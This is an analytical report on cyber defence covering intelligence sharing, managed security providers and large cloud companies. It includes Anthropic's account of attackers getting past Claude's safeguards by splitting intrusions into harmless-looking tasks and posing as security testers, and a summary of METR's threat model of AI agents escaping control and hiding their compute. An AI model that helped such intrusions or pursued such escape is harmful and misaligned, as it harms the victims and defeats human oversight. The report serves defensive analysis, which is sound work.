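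In a 2005 model of two competing firms, Gal-Or and Ghose found that sharing is more valuable in more competitive industries, even though a bank, for example, could gain customers from a rival's breach. They also found that larger firms benefit more from sharing. In their model, sharing and security spending reinforce each other, so a firm that shares more has reason to invest more.

Gordon and his co-authors expected firms to spend less once others' information made them safer. The interviews with intelligence customers fit Gal-Or and Ghose's view somewhat better, because the customers needed skilled staff to use what they bought. A team lead at one bank put the cost of an intelligence team at €1 million to €1.5 million a year, several times the price of a feed. If this is typical, shared intelligence will help well-defended owners most and do little to close the gap with trailing-edge organisations.

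### Comparing logs without revealing them

Cryptography might let owners learn from each other's telemetry without seeing it. *Private set intersection* lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists while hiding the rest. If the entries are IPv4 addresses, exchanging hashes of them isn't safe, because there are only about 4.3 billion possible addresses and the other company could hash them all and look for matches.

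In one common method, the first company has a secret number a and the second has a secret number b. The first company converts each entry x on its list into a number H(x), raises it to the power a and sends the result to the second company, which raises it to the power b to get H(x)^(ab). For each entry y on the second company's list, the second company does the first step and the first company does the second, which gives H(y)^(ba). The order of the powers makes no difference, so the results match when x and y are the same. The method uses a kind of arithmetic that makes it practically impossible to work backwards from a result to the original entry.

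This would suit a case like the Hugging Face attack, where each company held records of the same stolen credentials. But it would have helped only if both companies had entered those credentials before either knew the other was involved. It also finds only exact matches, so an attacker who changes address can evade it as easily as an ordinary blocklist.

*Federated learning* can find less obvious patterns. Each owner trains a copy of a detection model on its own logs and sends only the changed model settings to a coordinator. The coordinator combines them into a new shared model

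w = Σ (n_k/n) w_k

where w_k stands for the settings from owner k, n_k is the number of records that owner used, and n is the total across all owners. The coordinator sends the new model back, and the process repeats. The logs never leave their owners, and a town with little data gets a detector that has learned from everybody.

Averaging is less useful for a new attack. If a thousand owners have equal amounts of data and only one has seen the attack, that owner's settings make up a thousandth of the average. The shared model may hardly change until the attack has hit many more owners. Owners also need to know which of their past records were malicious, and a trailing-edge organisation usually doesn't know.

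The privacy is also incomplete, because researchers have reconstructed training data from the settings that participants send. Encryption can prevent the coordinator from seeing anything but the combined result, but the coordinator then can't easily tell if an attacker has taken over one participant and is teaching the model to ignore certain traffic. Most published tests divide an existing dataset among simulated owners, which leaves out many of the difficulties of running such a system across real companies. Even so, both techniques reduce the legal and commercial reasons for withholding telemetry.

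### When every attack looks different

An indicator is useful only while the attacker keeps using it. Suppose an attacker uses one address against a steady stream of victims for L days, and other owners can block it after d days. Blocking then protects at most a fraction

1 − d/L

of the victims. With the 72-hour process above, d is 3. If the attacker keeps the address for 30 days, sharing can protect 90% of the victims, but if the attacker changes it every three days, sharing can't protect anyone. An AI that used a new address and a new program for every victim would make these indicators worthless however fast they travelled.

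Many indicators were already short-lived in 2018. In 30 of the 47 address feeds that Li and colleagues studied, over 90% of the addresses appeared only once in almost eight months, though this is partly because some feeds keep an address listed instead of adding it again. AI will probably make indicators even shorter-lived, since a model can rewrite a program for each target at almost no cost. None of the feed studies has measured whether AI attackers do this in practice.

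An attacker needs hosting accounts, payment methods and stolen credentials, which are harder to replace than a file. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reused several of the credentials they had found. Behaviour is even harder to change, because a thief who wants passwords has to read them from somewhere. If AI attackers vary everything that is easy to vary, defenders will need to exchange more descriptions of behaviour, which they now share mostly as reports for people to read.

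An AI model could read another victim's report, write a detection rule for the recipient's own logs, and test it on last month's traffic to count the false alarms. Since few shared indicators come with a rule, this could be a big improvement. It would also require less of analysts' time, which Bouwman and colleagues found that customers were trying hardest to save.

AI could also make the exchange faster. If it removed private data and formatted the indicators in minutes, the clinic's 72 hours would fall to about 62. If the lawyers also approved certain kinds of indicator in advance, the total would fall to about 38 hours, and if recipients blocked addresses automatically, it would fall further to about 26. The clinic's own detection and investigation would take up nearly all of the remaining 26 hours. Notifying victims within minutes, as the FBI aims to do, wouldn't shorten that stage, because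 the FBI has nothing to pass on until somebody has noticed the attack.

Attackers can also exploit automatic blocking. By slipping a false report into an exchange, they could get the address of a hospital's laboratory or a bank's payment system onto thousands of blocklists within minutes. Exchanges could require confirmation from a second member, but the COVID-19 coalition's experience suggests that this would leave out many of the newest threats. For ordinary web traffic, a better compromise seems to be a block that expires after an hour unless a person or a second source confirms the threat. For a connection that a hospital can't do without, a person should probably approve the block first, even if that takes longer.

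## Managed security providers

An owner can deal with all three obstacles to outside help (capacity, telemetry and permission) by signing a contract before an attack. A managed security provider employs analysts and buys computing power for all its clients to share. It collects telemetry from each client, and the contract can authorise it to disconnect machines or disable accounts without asking first. The usual form of this service is *managed detection and response*. The provider installs *endpoint detection and response* software, which records what programs do on each laptop and server and can cut a machine off from the network. The provider's staff watch the results day and night.

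Sharing staff saves a lot of money. Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees after holidays and sickness. If each costs $100,000 a year, the post costs $500,000, far more than a dental practice can pay. A provider that runs ten such posts for 400 clients could cover the cost with $12,500 from each. (These numbers are invented.)

### From one alert to four clients

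Suppose that at 1:20 a.m. the software at one of those clients, a dental practice, raises an alert. A receptionist's account has connected through the VPN that staff use for remote access and tried to reach 40 machines in a minute. An analyst checks the practice's telemetry and sees that the receptionist has never worked at night. The contract lets the provider disable staff accounts and isolate laptops immediately, and by 1:35 the analyst has done both. But the contract requires a phone call before anyone touches the server that holds the appointments, so the analyst rings the practice manager.

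The analyst then searches the other 399 clients' telemetry. The intruder's address also appears at a law firm and a builders' merchant, and a warehouse shows the same burst of connections from a different address. The analyst disables the accounts at the law firm and the merchant. The warehouse pays only for alerts, so the analyst phones instead and gets voicemail. By the end of the shift, a new rule checks for the same pattern at all 400 clients.

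In the earlier clinic example, a warning took 72 hours to reach another owner's blocklist. The provider avoids most of that delay because it already holds all its customers' logs, so no lawyer has to approve a disclosure and nobody has to put the evidence into a standard format. It can also search for the intruder's behaviour as well as the address, and a search for the address alone would have missed the warehouse.

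At-Bay is an American insurer that also sells managed detection and response. Its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) describes a real case that began in much the same way. At 2:10 a.m., an intruder with stolen VPN credentials began probing 126 of a client's machines. At-Bay's staff noticed within 10 minutes and shut the intruder out within 15, before any system was lost. At-Bay picked this case to advertise its service, and it doesn't publish an average response time.

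Minutes can matter in detecting an intruder. Akira, the ransomware group behind more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, often went from first entry to encryption within hours or even minutes. Lohn's model of detection assumes that an owner is equally likely to notice an intruder at any moment. Under that assumption, an owner that takes eight hours on average to notice intruders has only a 22% chance of catching one who needs two hours to reach encryption. An owner that takes 15 minutes on average would miss fewer than one in a thousand such intruders.

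### What a provider can't do for its clients

A shared reserve fails when emergencies coincide. Ten analysts are enough on a night when two or three clients need help, but if a flaw in a common product exposes 100 clients at once, each analyst has ten clients to help. Akira came close to causing this in 2025. It concentrated on companies with SonicWall remote-access devices, which were present in 86% of its attacks, and the frequency of At-Bay's ransomware claims more than doubled between the second and third quarters. Software can isolate 100 machines as easily as one, so the shortage of analysts would mostly affect investigation and recovery.

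If a contract allows the provider only to send alerts, the owner has to act on them, which is a problem at night. According to At-Bay, two-thirds of Akira's attacks came outside business hours. This doesn't show that Akira timed its attacks deliberately, because about three-quarters of the week falls outside a 40-hour working week. But an alert-only contract is of little use to an owner who has nobody to answer the phone during those hours.

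Providers see only the machines that run their software or send them logs. Equifax's own staff overlooked the old application that intruders used to get in, so they probably wouldn't have asked a provider to watch it.

The client still has to fix whatever let the intruder in. In 2025, 87% of At-Bay's ransomware claims began with a remote-access service. A provider can disable a stolen account, but the client has to decide to replace the remote-access device and pay for it. Recovery can also be slow, and roughly one ransomware incident in ten causes more than 30 days of downtime.

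### Who has a provider

The best figures on adoption come from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covered a random sample of 2,112 businesses in late 2025.

| Business size | Has an external security provider | Has a continuity plan that covers cyber security |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (1–9 employees) | 44% | 29% |
| Small (10–49) | 64% | 44% |
| Medium (50–249) | 70% | 73% |
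| Large (250 or more) | 42% | 85% |

Large businesses probably rely more on their own staff. Among micro businesses, the share with a provider rose from 39% to 44% in a year.

An "external provider" can offer much less than round-the-clock monitoring. It might be a consultant who sets up a firewall, for example. Of all businesses, 48% had a provider, but only 32% had used security monitoring tools in the past year. Even if every business that used such tools also had a provider, a third of businesses with a provider had not used them, or didn't know that they had. By the same reasoning, at least three in ten small businesses with a provider had no plan for continuing to operate after an attack.

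A survey by the security vendor WatchGuard found a higher figure for monitoring specifically, with 57% of smaller firms using managed threat detection and response, according to TechInformed's *Concerns over AI threat push SMBs toward 24/7 security*. The government's random sample deserves more weight because vendors have a reason to publish figures that make their product look normal.

Prices are harder to establish. At-Bay says its service costs a fraction of what an in-house team would, but its report doesn't give a price.

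### Whether clients lose less

At-Bay's claims records are better evidence than a survey because they cover attacks that cost the insurer money. In those records, 60% of Akira's victims already had leading endpoint detection software, but the only victims that avoided full encryption also had a team watching it around the clock. None of At-Bay's own managed detection clients filed an Akira claim in 2025.

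This sounds decisive, but two numbers are missing. At-Bay doesn't say how many victims had round-the-clock monitoring and suffered full encryption anyway, so nobody can work out how often monitoring failed. It also doesn't say how many managed clients it had. Suppose Akira successfully attacked one policyholder in 500 that year. With 300 managed clients, there would be a 55% chance of seeing no claims even if the service were useless. With 3,000, the chance would be about one in 400. (At-Bay also advertises a "99.999% incident avoidance rate" without explaining what it is a percentage of.)

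Buyers may also have been safer to begin with. A company that pays for monitoring probably patches faster and is more likely to have replaced its riskiest devices, and At-Bay doesn't correct for this. The comparison of victims is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out attacks that never led to a claim, which may include those a provider stopped in 15 minutes. At-Bay profits from selling the service, but it also pays when an insured client suffers a loss, so it has some reason to care whether monitoring works.

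At-Bay's Adam Tyra has been less emphatic than the report. In Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*, he says professional monitoring has no close substitute, but that companies not ready for it can get "almost the same level of protection" from effective endpoint software. This is hard to reconcile with the 60% figure unless many of those victims had configured their software badly.

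Sophos, which sells managed detection, commissioned a study of 282 insurance claims by 232 organisations with 50 to 3,000 employees. *Quantifying ROI* reports that recovery times after ransomware were most predictable for organisations with a managed service and least predictable for those that ran detection software themselves. All the organisations used multi-factor authentication when they were attacked, which removes one possible difference between the groups. But every organisation in the study had made a claim, so the results can't show whether managed detection stops attacks from succeeding.

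An insurer could settle much of this by giving free monitoring to a random half of its small policyholders and comparing the two halves' claims.

### What AI has changed so far

There is little public evidence about providers' use of AI agents, and most of it comes from companies that sell the service. At-Bay describes its monitoring as AI-powered, but credits the results against Akira to "actual human experts watching the network".

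At-Bay's email team handled more than a million alerts between September 2025 and March 2026, or about 200 an hour. If each alert took five minutes to review, 16 people would have to be working at all times, which would require a staff of about 80. Automation presumably dismisses most of the alerts, though the company doesn't say what share reaches a person. When staff find a new kind of attack, they write automatic rules that protect all of the email service's customers.

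Agents that could investigate alerts reliably would ease the shortage of analysts during a simultaneous attack, because a provider can rent chips much faster than it can hire people. A provider could also prepare for refusals like those that delayed Hugging Face's investigation, so that no client would have to run its own model.

Letting agents act is riskier than letting them investigate. If an agent handled At-Bay's volume of email alerts and wrongly disabled an account after one alert in a thousand, it would make about five such mistakes a day. A receptionist who can't log in can phone for help, so it would make sense for contracts to let agents disable ordinary accounts well before letting them shut down servers.

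### When the provider is the way in

The access that lets a provider defend 400 clients also lets an intruder attack them. On 2 July 2021, criminals working with the REvil ransomware group exploited a flaw in VSA, a program made by the company Kaseya. Its main users were *managed service providers*, which run other organisations' IT and often their security. They used VSA to maintain clients' computers remotely. The criminals took over VSA servers and used them to spread ransomware to the computers those servers managed.

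Kaseya said the attack directly compromised fewer than 60 of its customers and, through them, fewer than 1,500 other businesses (quoted in Rapid7, 2021). *Kaseya Ransomware Attack 'Going to Be Another SolarWinds'* (Gately, 2021) reported that about 70% of the direct victims were managed providers. At those upper limits, the average is about 36 affected clients per provider. Outside experts suspected that Kaseya's total was too low (*Number of victims in major ransomware attack still unclear*, The Star, 2021). One provider, VelzArt, reportedly had 200 to 300 affected clients (*Kaseya releases security patch as companies continue to recover*, Dark Reading).

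The Kaseya ransomware attack could have reached far more businesses. CBS News' *Up to 1,500 businesses compromised by latest ransomware attack, Kaseya CEO says* reports that Kaseya's customers managed between 800,000 and 1,000,000 small businesses, so on Kaseya's count the attack reached at most 1,500 of them, or about 0.2%. Kaseya shut down access to the software within an hour of the first warnings.

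Kaseya took its cloud servers offline, although it had no evidence that the attack had reached any customer who used them, and advised customers who ran their own servers to switch them off. It began restoring service on 11 July, according to CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* (2021). For nine days, providers that depended on VSA had to find another way to look after all their clients, including those the attack had not harmed.

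In Cloud Hopper, a years-long espionage campaign, hackers whom the US government linked to China's Ministry of State Security stole the passwords of providers' staff, then used the providers' normal connections to enter clients' networks. In 2019, Reuters reported that the hackers had broken into eight large technology providers, including IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. A US indictment from December 2018 described one provider with affected clients in at least 12 countries. Neither Reuters nor the indictment gave a full count of affected clients.

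Providers don't seem to be much harder to break into than other companies. In CyberSmart's *MSP Report 2026* (2026), a vendor survey with 350 responses, 75% of managed service providers reported at least one breach in the past year. Nearly 75% of the smaller firms in WatchGuard's survey reported a security incident, although the two surveys asked different questions. Many of the providers' breaches were probably minor and never reached a client.

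Hiring a provider can lower the average risk while making the worst case worse. Suppose each of 400 clients, working alone, has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year. The provider cuts this to 1% but adds a 1% annual chance of an attack that reaches all 400 through the provider. The expected number of breaches falls from 20 a year to about 8, but in one year out of a hundred, all 400 clients suffer a breach at once. With these invented numbers, clients gain on average as long as the chance of a provider-wide attack stays below 4% a year.

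### Limiting and regulating the provider's access

A provider can reduce the danger by using a separate administrator account for each client, with a second login step. One stolen password would then open at most one client's systems. These measures would have made Cloud Hopper much slower, but they wouldn't have stopped the Kaseya attack, because the criminals took over a program that already had access to the clients' machines.

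Narrower permissions would help more in that case. If a provider's software can isolate machines and disable accounts but can't install anything, an intruder who captures it can cause an outage but can't use it to deliver ransomware. Somebody else would then have to install the client's patches. A provider could also require a second person to approve any action that affects more than, say, 20 clients at once, though this would slow its response to a real attack on 100 clients.

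Regulation could make providers adopt such measures. UK managed service providers have largely escaped government oversight, according to ITPro's *How the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill could impact MSPs*. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would put many of them under the Information Commissioner. Slaughter and May's *What will the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mean for your organisation?* (2025) cites an estimate that the bill would cover at least 900. With that many providers, defence would remain divided even if every owner hired one, because each provider compares telemetry only among its own clients.

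The Bill wasn't yet law in early December 2026, and the House of Lords was due to consider the latest amendments on the 7th. Secondary legislation will later set the detailed rules on security measures and incident reports (Mayer Brown, 2025).

Under the proposals, a provider would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send a full report within 72. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the provider's duty to identify and tell affected customers would begin after the full report. A client could wait three days or more for the required warning, which would be too late in an attack like the one on Kaseya's customers. The duty would be more useful against a campaign like Cloud Hopper. Reuters found that some providers had kept information from hacked clients for fear of lawsuits and bad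 publicity, and those clients could have used a warning even months after the break-in.

The UK's proposals follow the EU's NIS2 directive, which already covers managed providers (Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). But France's National Assembly passed its version of the directive only in November 2026, two years after the deadline, and the French cybersecurity agency expects full compliance by the end of 2028 (Alliancy's *NIS 2 : l’Assemblée adopte enfin la loi qui impose la cybersécurité*).

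### Who remains unserved

More than half of the micro businesses in the UK government survey and three-quarters of the charities had no external security provider. The survey excludes sole traders and most public bodies, including town councils and hospitals. Money is part of the reason organizations go without a provider. In an interview for the survey, someone at a small health and social care business said the company couldn't just find "18 grand" for new computer systems. Such a company may not be able to replace the VPN device that a provider warns it about, let alone pay the provider.

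These owners can no longer count on being too small to attack. Among At-Bay's policyholders with less than $25 million in revenue, ransomware claims became 21% more frequent in 2025, and the average loss rose 40% to $422,000. Larger companies still made claims more often. At-Bay attributes the rise among smaller companies to Akira, which looked for exposed devices and attacked whoever owned them. The rise fits Murphy and Stone's prediction that trailing-edge organisations will lose the protection of being unprofitable targets, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause.

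Murphy and Stone also point out that companies with weak security tend to increase their spending sharply only after a successful attack. Many owners without a provider may hire one at that point. An owner that first calls a provider during an attack has none of the provider's software installed, has no past telemetry for the provider's analysts to search, and has not agreed which machines they may shut down.

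## Defence run by the large cloud companies

The large cloud companies own the machines they defend, whereas a managed security provider works on machines that belong to its clients. Cloud customers rent the machines or use software that runs on them. When a company moves its email from its own server to Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft takes over the patching and needs no further permission to do it. The obstacles in the fragmentation argument then no longer apply to that part of the company's defence.

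Many owners have made this move. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) credits Microsoft alone with more than a billion customers. (The Board was a panel of US officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents.)

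### What one operator can do for everybody

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most modern processors that could let one program read another's memory. The flaws were especially dangerous in the cloud, where different customers share a machine. Google moved its customers' running systems onto repaired machines without a restart. Microsoft moved up its planned maintenance and restarted the customer machines that still needed the fix. In Verizon's data, owners who patch for themselves took a median of 43 days to do so. Cloud customers still had to update the operating systems they had installed themselves.

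Like a managed security provider, a cloud company can compare what happens to its customers, or *tenants*, but it has far more of them. Suppose an attacker tries one stolen password at each of 5,000 tenants. Each tenant sees a single failed login, which looks like an employee's typing mistake, but the cloud company sees 5,000 failures in an hour from related addresses and can block the attacker at all of them before any tenant notices.

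Spare capacity helps against attacks that try to overwhelm a system with traffic. Microsoft said that in October 2025 its cloud absorbed a flood of 15.7 terabits per second aimed at one address in Australia. The same attack would have sent a hospital with a one-gigabit connection nearly 16,000 times the traffic its line could carry. The optimists are right to add up the defenders' resources for this kind of attack, because the provider can put its pooled capacity in front of any customer.

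The companies' own figures are a poor measure of how much protection this provides. Microsoft says it processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day, up from 65 trillion in 2023. A signal can be as minor as a single login. The count would rise if Microsoft gained customers, if attacks increased or if its software kept more detailed records, none of which would make a customer safer. The share of intrusions that Microsoft detects before the customer does would be more informative.

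### What stays with the customer

Cloud contracts divide the work under what the industry calls the *shared-responsibility model*. The division depends on what the customer buys.

| Layer | Customer rents a machine | Customer uses finished software, such as hosted email |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, network and chips | Provider | Provider |
| Software that keeps tenants apart | Provider | Provider |
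| Operating system | Customer | Provider |
| Application | Customer | Provider |
| Accounts, permissions and sharing settings | Customer | Customer |
| Laptops and equipment on the premises | Customer | Customer |

A customer's data can be stolen through a failure in the fifth row even when the provider does its job well. In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to copy data from customers of Snowflake, which stores companies' data in the hyperscalers' data centres. The criminals got in because the customers' accounts had no second login step, not by breaking into Snowflake's own systems. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant told roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. Snowflake has since begun to require the second step, which shows that a provider can reduce the customer's share of the work by changing a default.

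Small firms seem to have trouble controlling access and configuring cloud platforms. In the survey behind *Cybersecurity Issues and Practices in a Cloud Context* (2021), unauthorised access was the largest category of cloud threat for micro businesses, at 22%, and misconfigured platforms made up 11% of threats for small businesses. *Cloud Security Architecture and Implementation* (2018) concluded that customers had probably caused most of the few cloud breaches then on record, though it relied mainly on a handful of cases.

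The last row includes blood analysers, factory robots and the controllers that open a water utility's valves. Many of these are old, and they have to keep working when the internet connection fails, so their owners can't move them to a data centre. The row also includes the remote-access devices that ransomware groups have favoured. Attackers got in through VPNs in 38% of At-Bay's ransomware claims with a known entry point in 2023, and in 73% in 2025.

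Over the same period, email, which is defended centrally, seems to have become much harder to use for ransomware. None of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025 began with an email, and the insurer credits the companies that filter email for their customers. Ransomware groups evidently moved to routes that nobody was filtering for the victim. Criminals still used email for fraud, which needs no malicious attachment, and more than half of all At-Bay's claims started there.

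### Whether moving to the cloud reduces breaches

At-Bay's records also suggest that owners who gave up local equipment were safer. In 2024, businesses with an on-premises VPN device were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as those with a cloud-based VPN or none, according to the company's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%*. Some of the difference may be due to the kind of business that keeps such a device, since a firm with no VPN may have little worth reaching remotely.

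Older evidence from researchers with no commercial stake supports the same conclusion. Menon, Jung and Ngac (2024), in *Unraveling the Impact of Cloud Adoption on Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare*, studied hospital records from 2011 to 2017 and found that adopting cloud applications made a data breach less likely. They tried to correct for the possibility that hospitals with better security were more likely to adopt them, and they describe the result as preliminary.

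The broadest study is *The drivers of cyber risk*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020). Using a database of more than 100,000 incidents, they found that cloud use is associated with lower costs, especially for relatively small incidents. They urge caution in interpreting this result, and they expect dependence on the cloud to increase the risk of extreme losses as the providers become essential to whole economies.

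That qualification is important because a few incidents account for most of the cost. In the sample that the paper uses for its main estimates, the average incident cost $12.4 million and the median about $100,000. If the cloud had prevented only the cheaper half of these incidents, half the victims would have been spared, but the total cost would have fallen by no more than about 0.4%.

There is reasonable evidence that the cloud reduces ordinary breaches, but it all predates the AI agents of 2026 and covers too few years to show much about very rare failures.

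### Stopping an attacker at the source

Attackers also rent servers from cloud companies, and some use AI models that run on another company's machines. The provider can then end an attack by closing the attacker's account, which protects all the attacker's targets at once, including those that don't know they are targets.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, more cautiously lists a "likely China nexus". GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed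 a handful of successful intrusions.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The group's software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. This worked until the sustained activity exposed them.

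Anthropic had the instructions for all 30 attacks, while each target had at most its own logs. Over ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. Its investigation did work that would otherwise have taken 30 separate investigations, each of which would have depended on the target noticing the attack.

Ten days is slow compared with the attacks, however. Anthropic describes two typical sequences, one from the first scan to a foothold and the other from a stolen password to a sorted copy of a database. Together they took 3 to 10 hours of Claude's time and 7 to 30 minutes of the human operators' time. The group could have repeated both many times before it lost its last account. There is also evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams by then. Closing an account stops the AI, but any back door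 left in a victim's network stays open until the victim finds it.

Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it sells Claude, the model it says helped with the investigation. It does report facts that count against Claude, including that the model sometimes invented findings, such as passwords that didn't work. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, links 37 of the company's labelled groups to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. A longer list could mean more attackers or better detection.

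A company that rents out bare chips is in a weaker position than one that runs a model, because it can see who pays, how busy the chips are and where traffic goes, but usually not what the customer is computing. Attackers can also exploit a provider's good reputation. In the six months to March 2026, 69% of At-Bay's alerts about the abuse of legitimate online services involved links through Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Security scanners treated the links as safe because they led to Cloudflare, and Cloudflare's bot defences blocked scanners that tried to look further.

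### Attackers beyond the provider's reach

A ban does the most damage to an attacker who has no good substitute for the provider's model. GTG-1002 could have switched to a model that anyone can download, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to analyse its logs. An attacker who switches loses only the difference in ability between the hosted model and the downloadable one, so the provider has little power to stop attacks if that difference is small.

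Attackers can also get around a cloud company's defences by using stolen accounts. An attacker who takes over a law firm's cloud account looks to the provider like a long-standing customer who pays on time, and the law firm gets the bill. The agents that attacked Hugging Face similarly used a program that belonged to a customer of Modal.

In 2024, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* considered AI agents that had escaped human control and had to support themselves. The agents would first need money, and METR estimated that they could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market in business email fraud. They would then have to buy computing power without a legal identity, perhaps through shell companies or by buying gaming graphics cards. Finally, they would spread themselves over many hidden clusters of machines so that the authorities couldn't shut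 them all down. After talking to experts, METR found no decisive barrier to any of this, and thought that competent agents could probably hide most of their clusters.

The last step depends on whether the clusters are separate. Suppose agents run 200 of them, and the police have a 2% chance of finding each one in a given month. If the discoveries are independent, the agents lose about four clusters a month and can replace them. If the agents pay for all 200 through the same account, the first discovery may expose the rest. Keeping 200 operations apart takes discipline and prevents the agents from sharing what they learn, so they would suffer from fragmentation too.

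The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is only limited evidence on this point. Its agents depended on OpenAI's machines throughout and communicated through shared storage that OpenAI could disable. They never had to find computing power that nobody could switch off, which is the hard part of METR's scenario. But they used stolen credentials and organised themselves without instructions, so the rest of the scenario is now easier to imagine.

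Being able to survive in hiding is also far from being able to do great harm. A hidden population with chips equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100s would have about 0.6% of the computing power that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. That would be negligible against the defenders' combined computing power, but it could still be far more than a town council or a small hospital can use to defend itself. A provider's account bans would no longer protect these owners.

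### One key for every mailbox

The same central position makes a provider's own failures dangerous. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system checks the password and issues a *token*, a short piece of data with a digital signature. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the secret signing key can therefore create a token for any user without a password.

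In May and June 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group that the Cyber Safety Review Board links to China, broke into email accounts hosted by Microsoft using a key the company had created in 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this. The key should have worked only for consumers' mailboxes, but another flaw let it open those of businesses and governments. Together the two mistakes gave the group access to almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The group read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

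The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June, although Microsoft was the one with a view across all its tenants. The next day, the department got several alerts from a rule that its own staff had written and nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The rule had given false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft. They could write the rule only because the department paid for a premium licence, which included a log that customers on cheaper plans didn't get.

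Microsoft's central position helped it respond once it knew of the intrusion. It identified the other 21 organisations, and it blocked the stolen key for every customer within days of recognising the forged tokens on 26 June. The 2021 attacks on Exchange, by contrast, affected only servers that organisations ran themselves, and the FBI was still removing back doors from them six weeks after Microsoft released its patches. Divided ownership slowed that repair, but it also meant that no single theft could have opened every organisation's mail.

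The Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Other cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked, and the Board blamed a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key, including the use of a secret quantum computer, and still didn't know when the Board reported. It had published a likely explanation in September 2023 and admitted to the Board in November that this was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024.

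A customer can't discover such things itself because it can't inspect the provider's systems, so it depends on investigators with the standing to ask. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

### Failures without an attacker

On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its software on Windows computers and crashed about 8.5 million of them, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them were at airlines, banks and hospitals. Like the large cloud companies, CrowdStrike can change millions of machines with one command.

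CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. Although the mistake was made centrally, much of the repair had to be done locally. The computers that had already crashed couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction, so in many cases somebody had to go to each machine, restart it in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. CrowdStrike had sent the file to everyone at once, and has since started to release such files in stages.

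The cloud companies' own outages are easier to repair. On 20 October 2025, two automatic processes at Amazon interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a database service in Virginia. Many of Amazon's other services relied on it, so websites and apps around the world stopped working. Amazon's staff restored the address in about three hours, but the knock-on effects lasted most of the day, and customers mostly had to wait.

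Amazon's customers in that region also had trouble starting new virtual machines for much of the day. A company that planned to rent extra computing power there in an emergency would have been unable to, because its reserve depended on the provider that had failed.

### Monoculture and the value of other defenders

Geer, Bace and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk. If nearly every computer runs the same software, one flaw exposes them all, much as one disease can destroy a region's crops if every farmer plants the same variety. Attackers also have the most to gain from studying the most widely used system. The argument applies even more strongly to a cloud service, whose customers share keys, staff and data centres as well as software.

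The usual objection is that variety makes systems harder and more expensive to maintain. A company with three kinds of server needs people who understand all three, and the least familiar one may go unpatched. In a monoculture, defenders have only one kind of system to fix, which is why shared patching works so well.

Dividing ownership does not guarantee variety. SonicWall devices were involved in 55% of At-Bay's ransomware claims that began with remote access in 2025. Separate companies owned these devices, but because they had all bought the same kind, they had the correlated risk of a monoculture, and each still had to do its own patching. Moving them to a well-run cloud service would have replaced an unmaintained monoculture with a larger one maintained by the provider.

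The case for keeping several defenders is stronger than the case for several kinds of software. If each of Storm-0558's 22 victims had kept its own watch, with an independent 10% chance of noticing the intrusion, the probability that at least one would notice would have been about 90%. A single central team would have to be very good to match that, and every customer would be exposed to anything it missed. One alert is enough if the provider then acts on it for all its customers. But customers need the logs to keep watch, so the Board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of them without extra charge. Microsoft has since given ordinary business customers access to the log that the State Department used.

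### Market power, privacy and national control

Selling that log as an extra was a commercial decision, and customers had little power to object. The UK's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year. Moving a large company's systems can take years. A provider whose customers can't easily leave has less reason to spend money on security those customers can't see. Fines and lawsuits might provide that incentive instead, but they usually come after a disaster.

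Detecting attacks at the source conflicts with customers' privacy. A cloud company that reads all its customers' activity is more likely to notice an attack, but it also learns the secrets of those customers, some of whom are its competitors. Stricter privacy rules give attackers more places to hide. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because it could examine how accounts were using Claude. If a chip-rental company inspected its customers' work as closely, hospitals and law firms might reasonably refuse to use it.

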